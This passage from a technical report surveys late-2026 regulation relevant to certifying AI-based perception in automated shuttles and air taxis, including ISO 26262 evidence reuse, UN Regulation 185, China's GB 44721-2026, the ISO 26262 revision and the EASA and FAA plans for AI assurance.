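An aircraft maker may be able to reuse an automotive supplier's structural coverage results for ASIL D software, if the supplier kept them. ISO 26262 highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage for this software, and DO-178C requires it at level A. This coverage requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. However, suppliers are often unwilling to show customers their source code and design records, and the ISO 26262 certificate is of little use without them. The aircraft maker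 should secure access in the contract before choosing the part.

Authorities have accepted commercial chips more readily than complete commercial computers. FAA and EASA guidance on airborne hardware, both numbered 20-152A, lets applicants use complex commercial chips that were not developed to DO-254. Applicants must show that the chip suits its intended use, track its known defects and manage changes by the manufacturer. An ASIL D certificate can support that case but doesn't replace it, and no published approval of a flight-critical computer seems to rest on ASIL D evidence alone. Mishra and Palanisamy mention that the EH216-S, a pilotless air taxi from the Chinese company EHang, has a type certificate, but this shows only that an authority will certify an aircraft without a pilot on board.

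A sensible first use of an automotive system in an aircraft would be a function whose failure is classified as minor or major, such as using a camera computer to suggest landing sites to a pilot. Reusing an aircraft system in a car has a clearer path under ISO 26262, whose part on supporting processes covers both integrating systems that were not developed to the standard and arguing from proven use.

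### Road vehicle rules in December 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for the first worldwide rules on automated driving. The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China. Sandhu and colleagues explain that it is not binding in a country until that country writes it into its own law. At a UN meeting in January, the US representative announced that the United States would publish the draft for comment, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

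Regulation 185 is not yet law either. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object. GlobalAutoRegs lists the official guidance on interpreting it as still under revision in September.

Both versions rely more on a safety case, an audited safety management system and in-service monitoring than on pass-fail tests. This is closer to aviation practice than older car regulation was, because the authority judges an argument and the organisation behind it. Virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The rules also assume that a network does not keep learning in the vehicle. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year.

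The benchmark is "a competent and careful human driver", which is stricter than the average driver used in the published comparisons with Waymo. There is no agreed crash rate for such drivers, so manufacturers and authorities will have to argue over one.

China has gone further and made its requirements mandatory. Its standard GB 44721-2026 covers Level 3 systems, in which a person must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which need no one to take over within their operational design domain (ODD). It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024, and SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes it as a legally binding minimum for market access. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that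 manufacturers must run simulations, field tests and road tests, and IGARR's *China* (2026) also lists an assessment of the safety case.

The Chinese representative told the UN forum that the national rules build on the global draft but contain more detailed provisions. One that matters for the shuttle requires a Level 4 vehicle to stop after a serious problem in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. A shuttle that always stops where it is might not comply if it could still have reached the kerb.

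ISO 26262 is under revision. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, on 14 October, so voting continues into early January. The testing company UL Solutions wrote in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that it did not expect the third edition before 2027. The Chinese version of that post, *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), lists the planned changes, which include adapting the software part to machine learning, adding guidance on training data, and covering systems that have to keep working after a failure. The last change would help air taxi makers, because suppliers would have to analyse shutdowns as well as wrong outputs.

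The revision won't cover missed pedestrians, because the draft of Part 8 still excludes nominal performance, as the first edition did. The draft also exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears, so the shuttle's makers could finish under the current edition.

A separate project might supply the numbers that ISO/PAS 8800, the existing specification for AI in road vehicles, leaves developers to set. China's standards administration has approved work on an international standard for automotive AI safety, with Chinese and US experts as joint leaders. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says the central figure is at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which developers would then divide among AI subsystems and scenarios (王, 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*).

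That rate, $10^{-4}$ per hour, is 10,000 times the shuttle's limit for fatal misses and about 30 times the rate of serious crashes in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. "Failure" therefore can't sensibly mean a serious crash, and presumably means an error that other safeguards usually catch. A rate this high would be practical to demonstrate, since ten shuttles could do it in a year of failure-free service. But the figure would be meaningless without a definition of failure, and the makers would still have to show that the other safeguards stop all but one in 10,000 failures.

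### Aviation rules in December 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, presenting them as specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. The Act applies directly to cars and civil aviation only in limited ways and relies on each sector's laws to bring in its requirements, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). An air taxi maker will therefore meet most of those requirements through EASA.

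Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them, AVweb reported. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not aircraft that fly without human involvement. For those, EASA has only the guidance in its June concept paper. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not yet appeared as of September.

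The FAA has moved more gradually. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it favours starting with lower-risk uses and learning from them, and it distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn. For now, applicants work under the existing rules and agree on a means of compliance for each project, as Collins Aerospace did for its network that recommends cruising altitudes. These agreements don't bind the FAA in later projects. A company that wants to put learned perception into an air taxi should therefore present its functional hazard assessment (FHA) and proposed evidence to the FAA before collecting training data, because the FAA's response may change what the company has to record.
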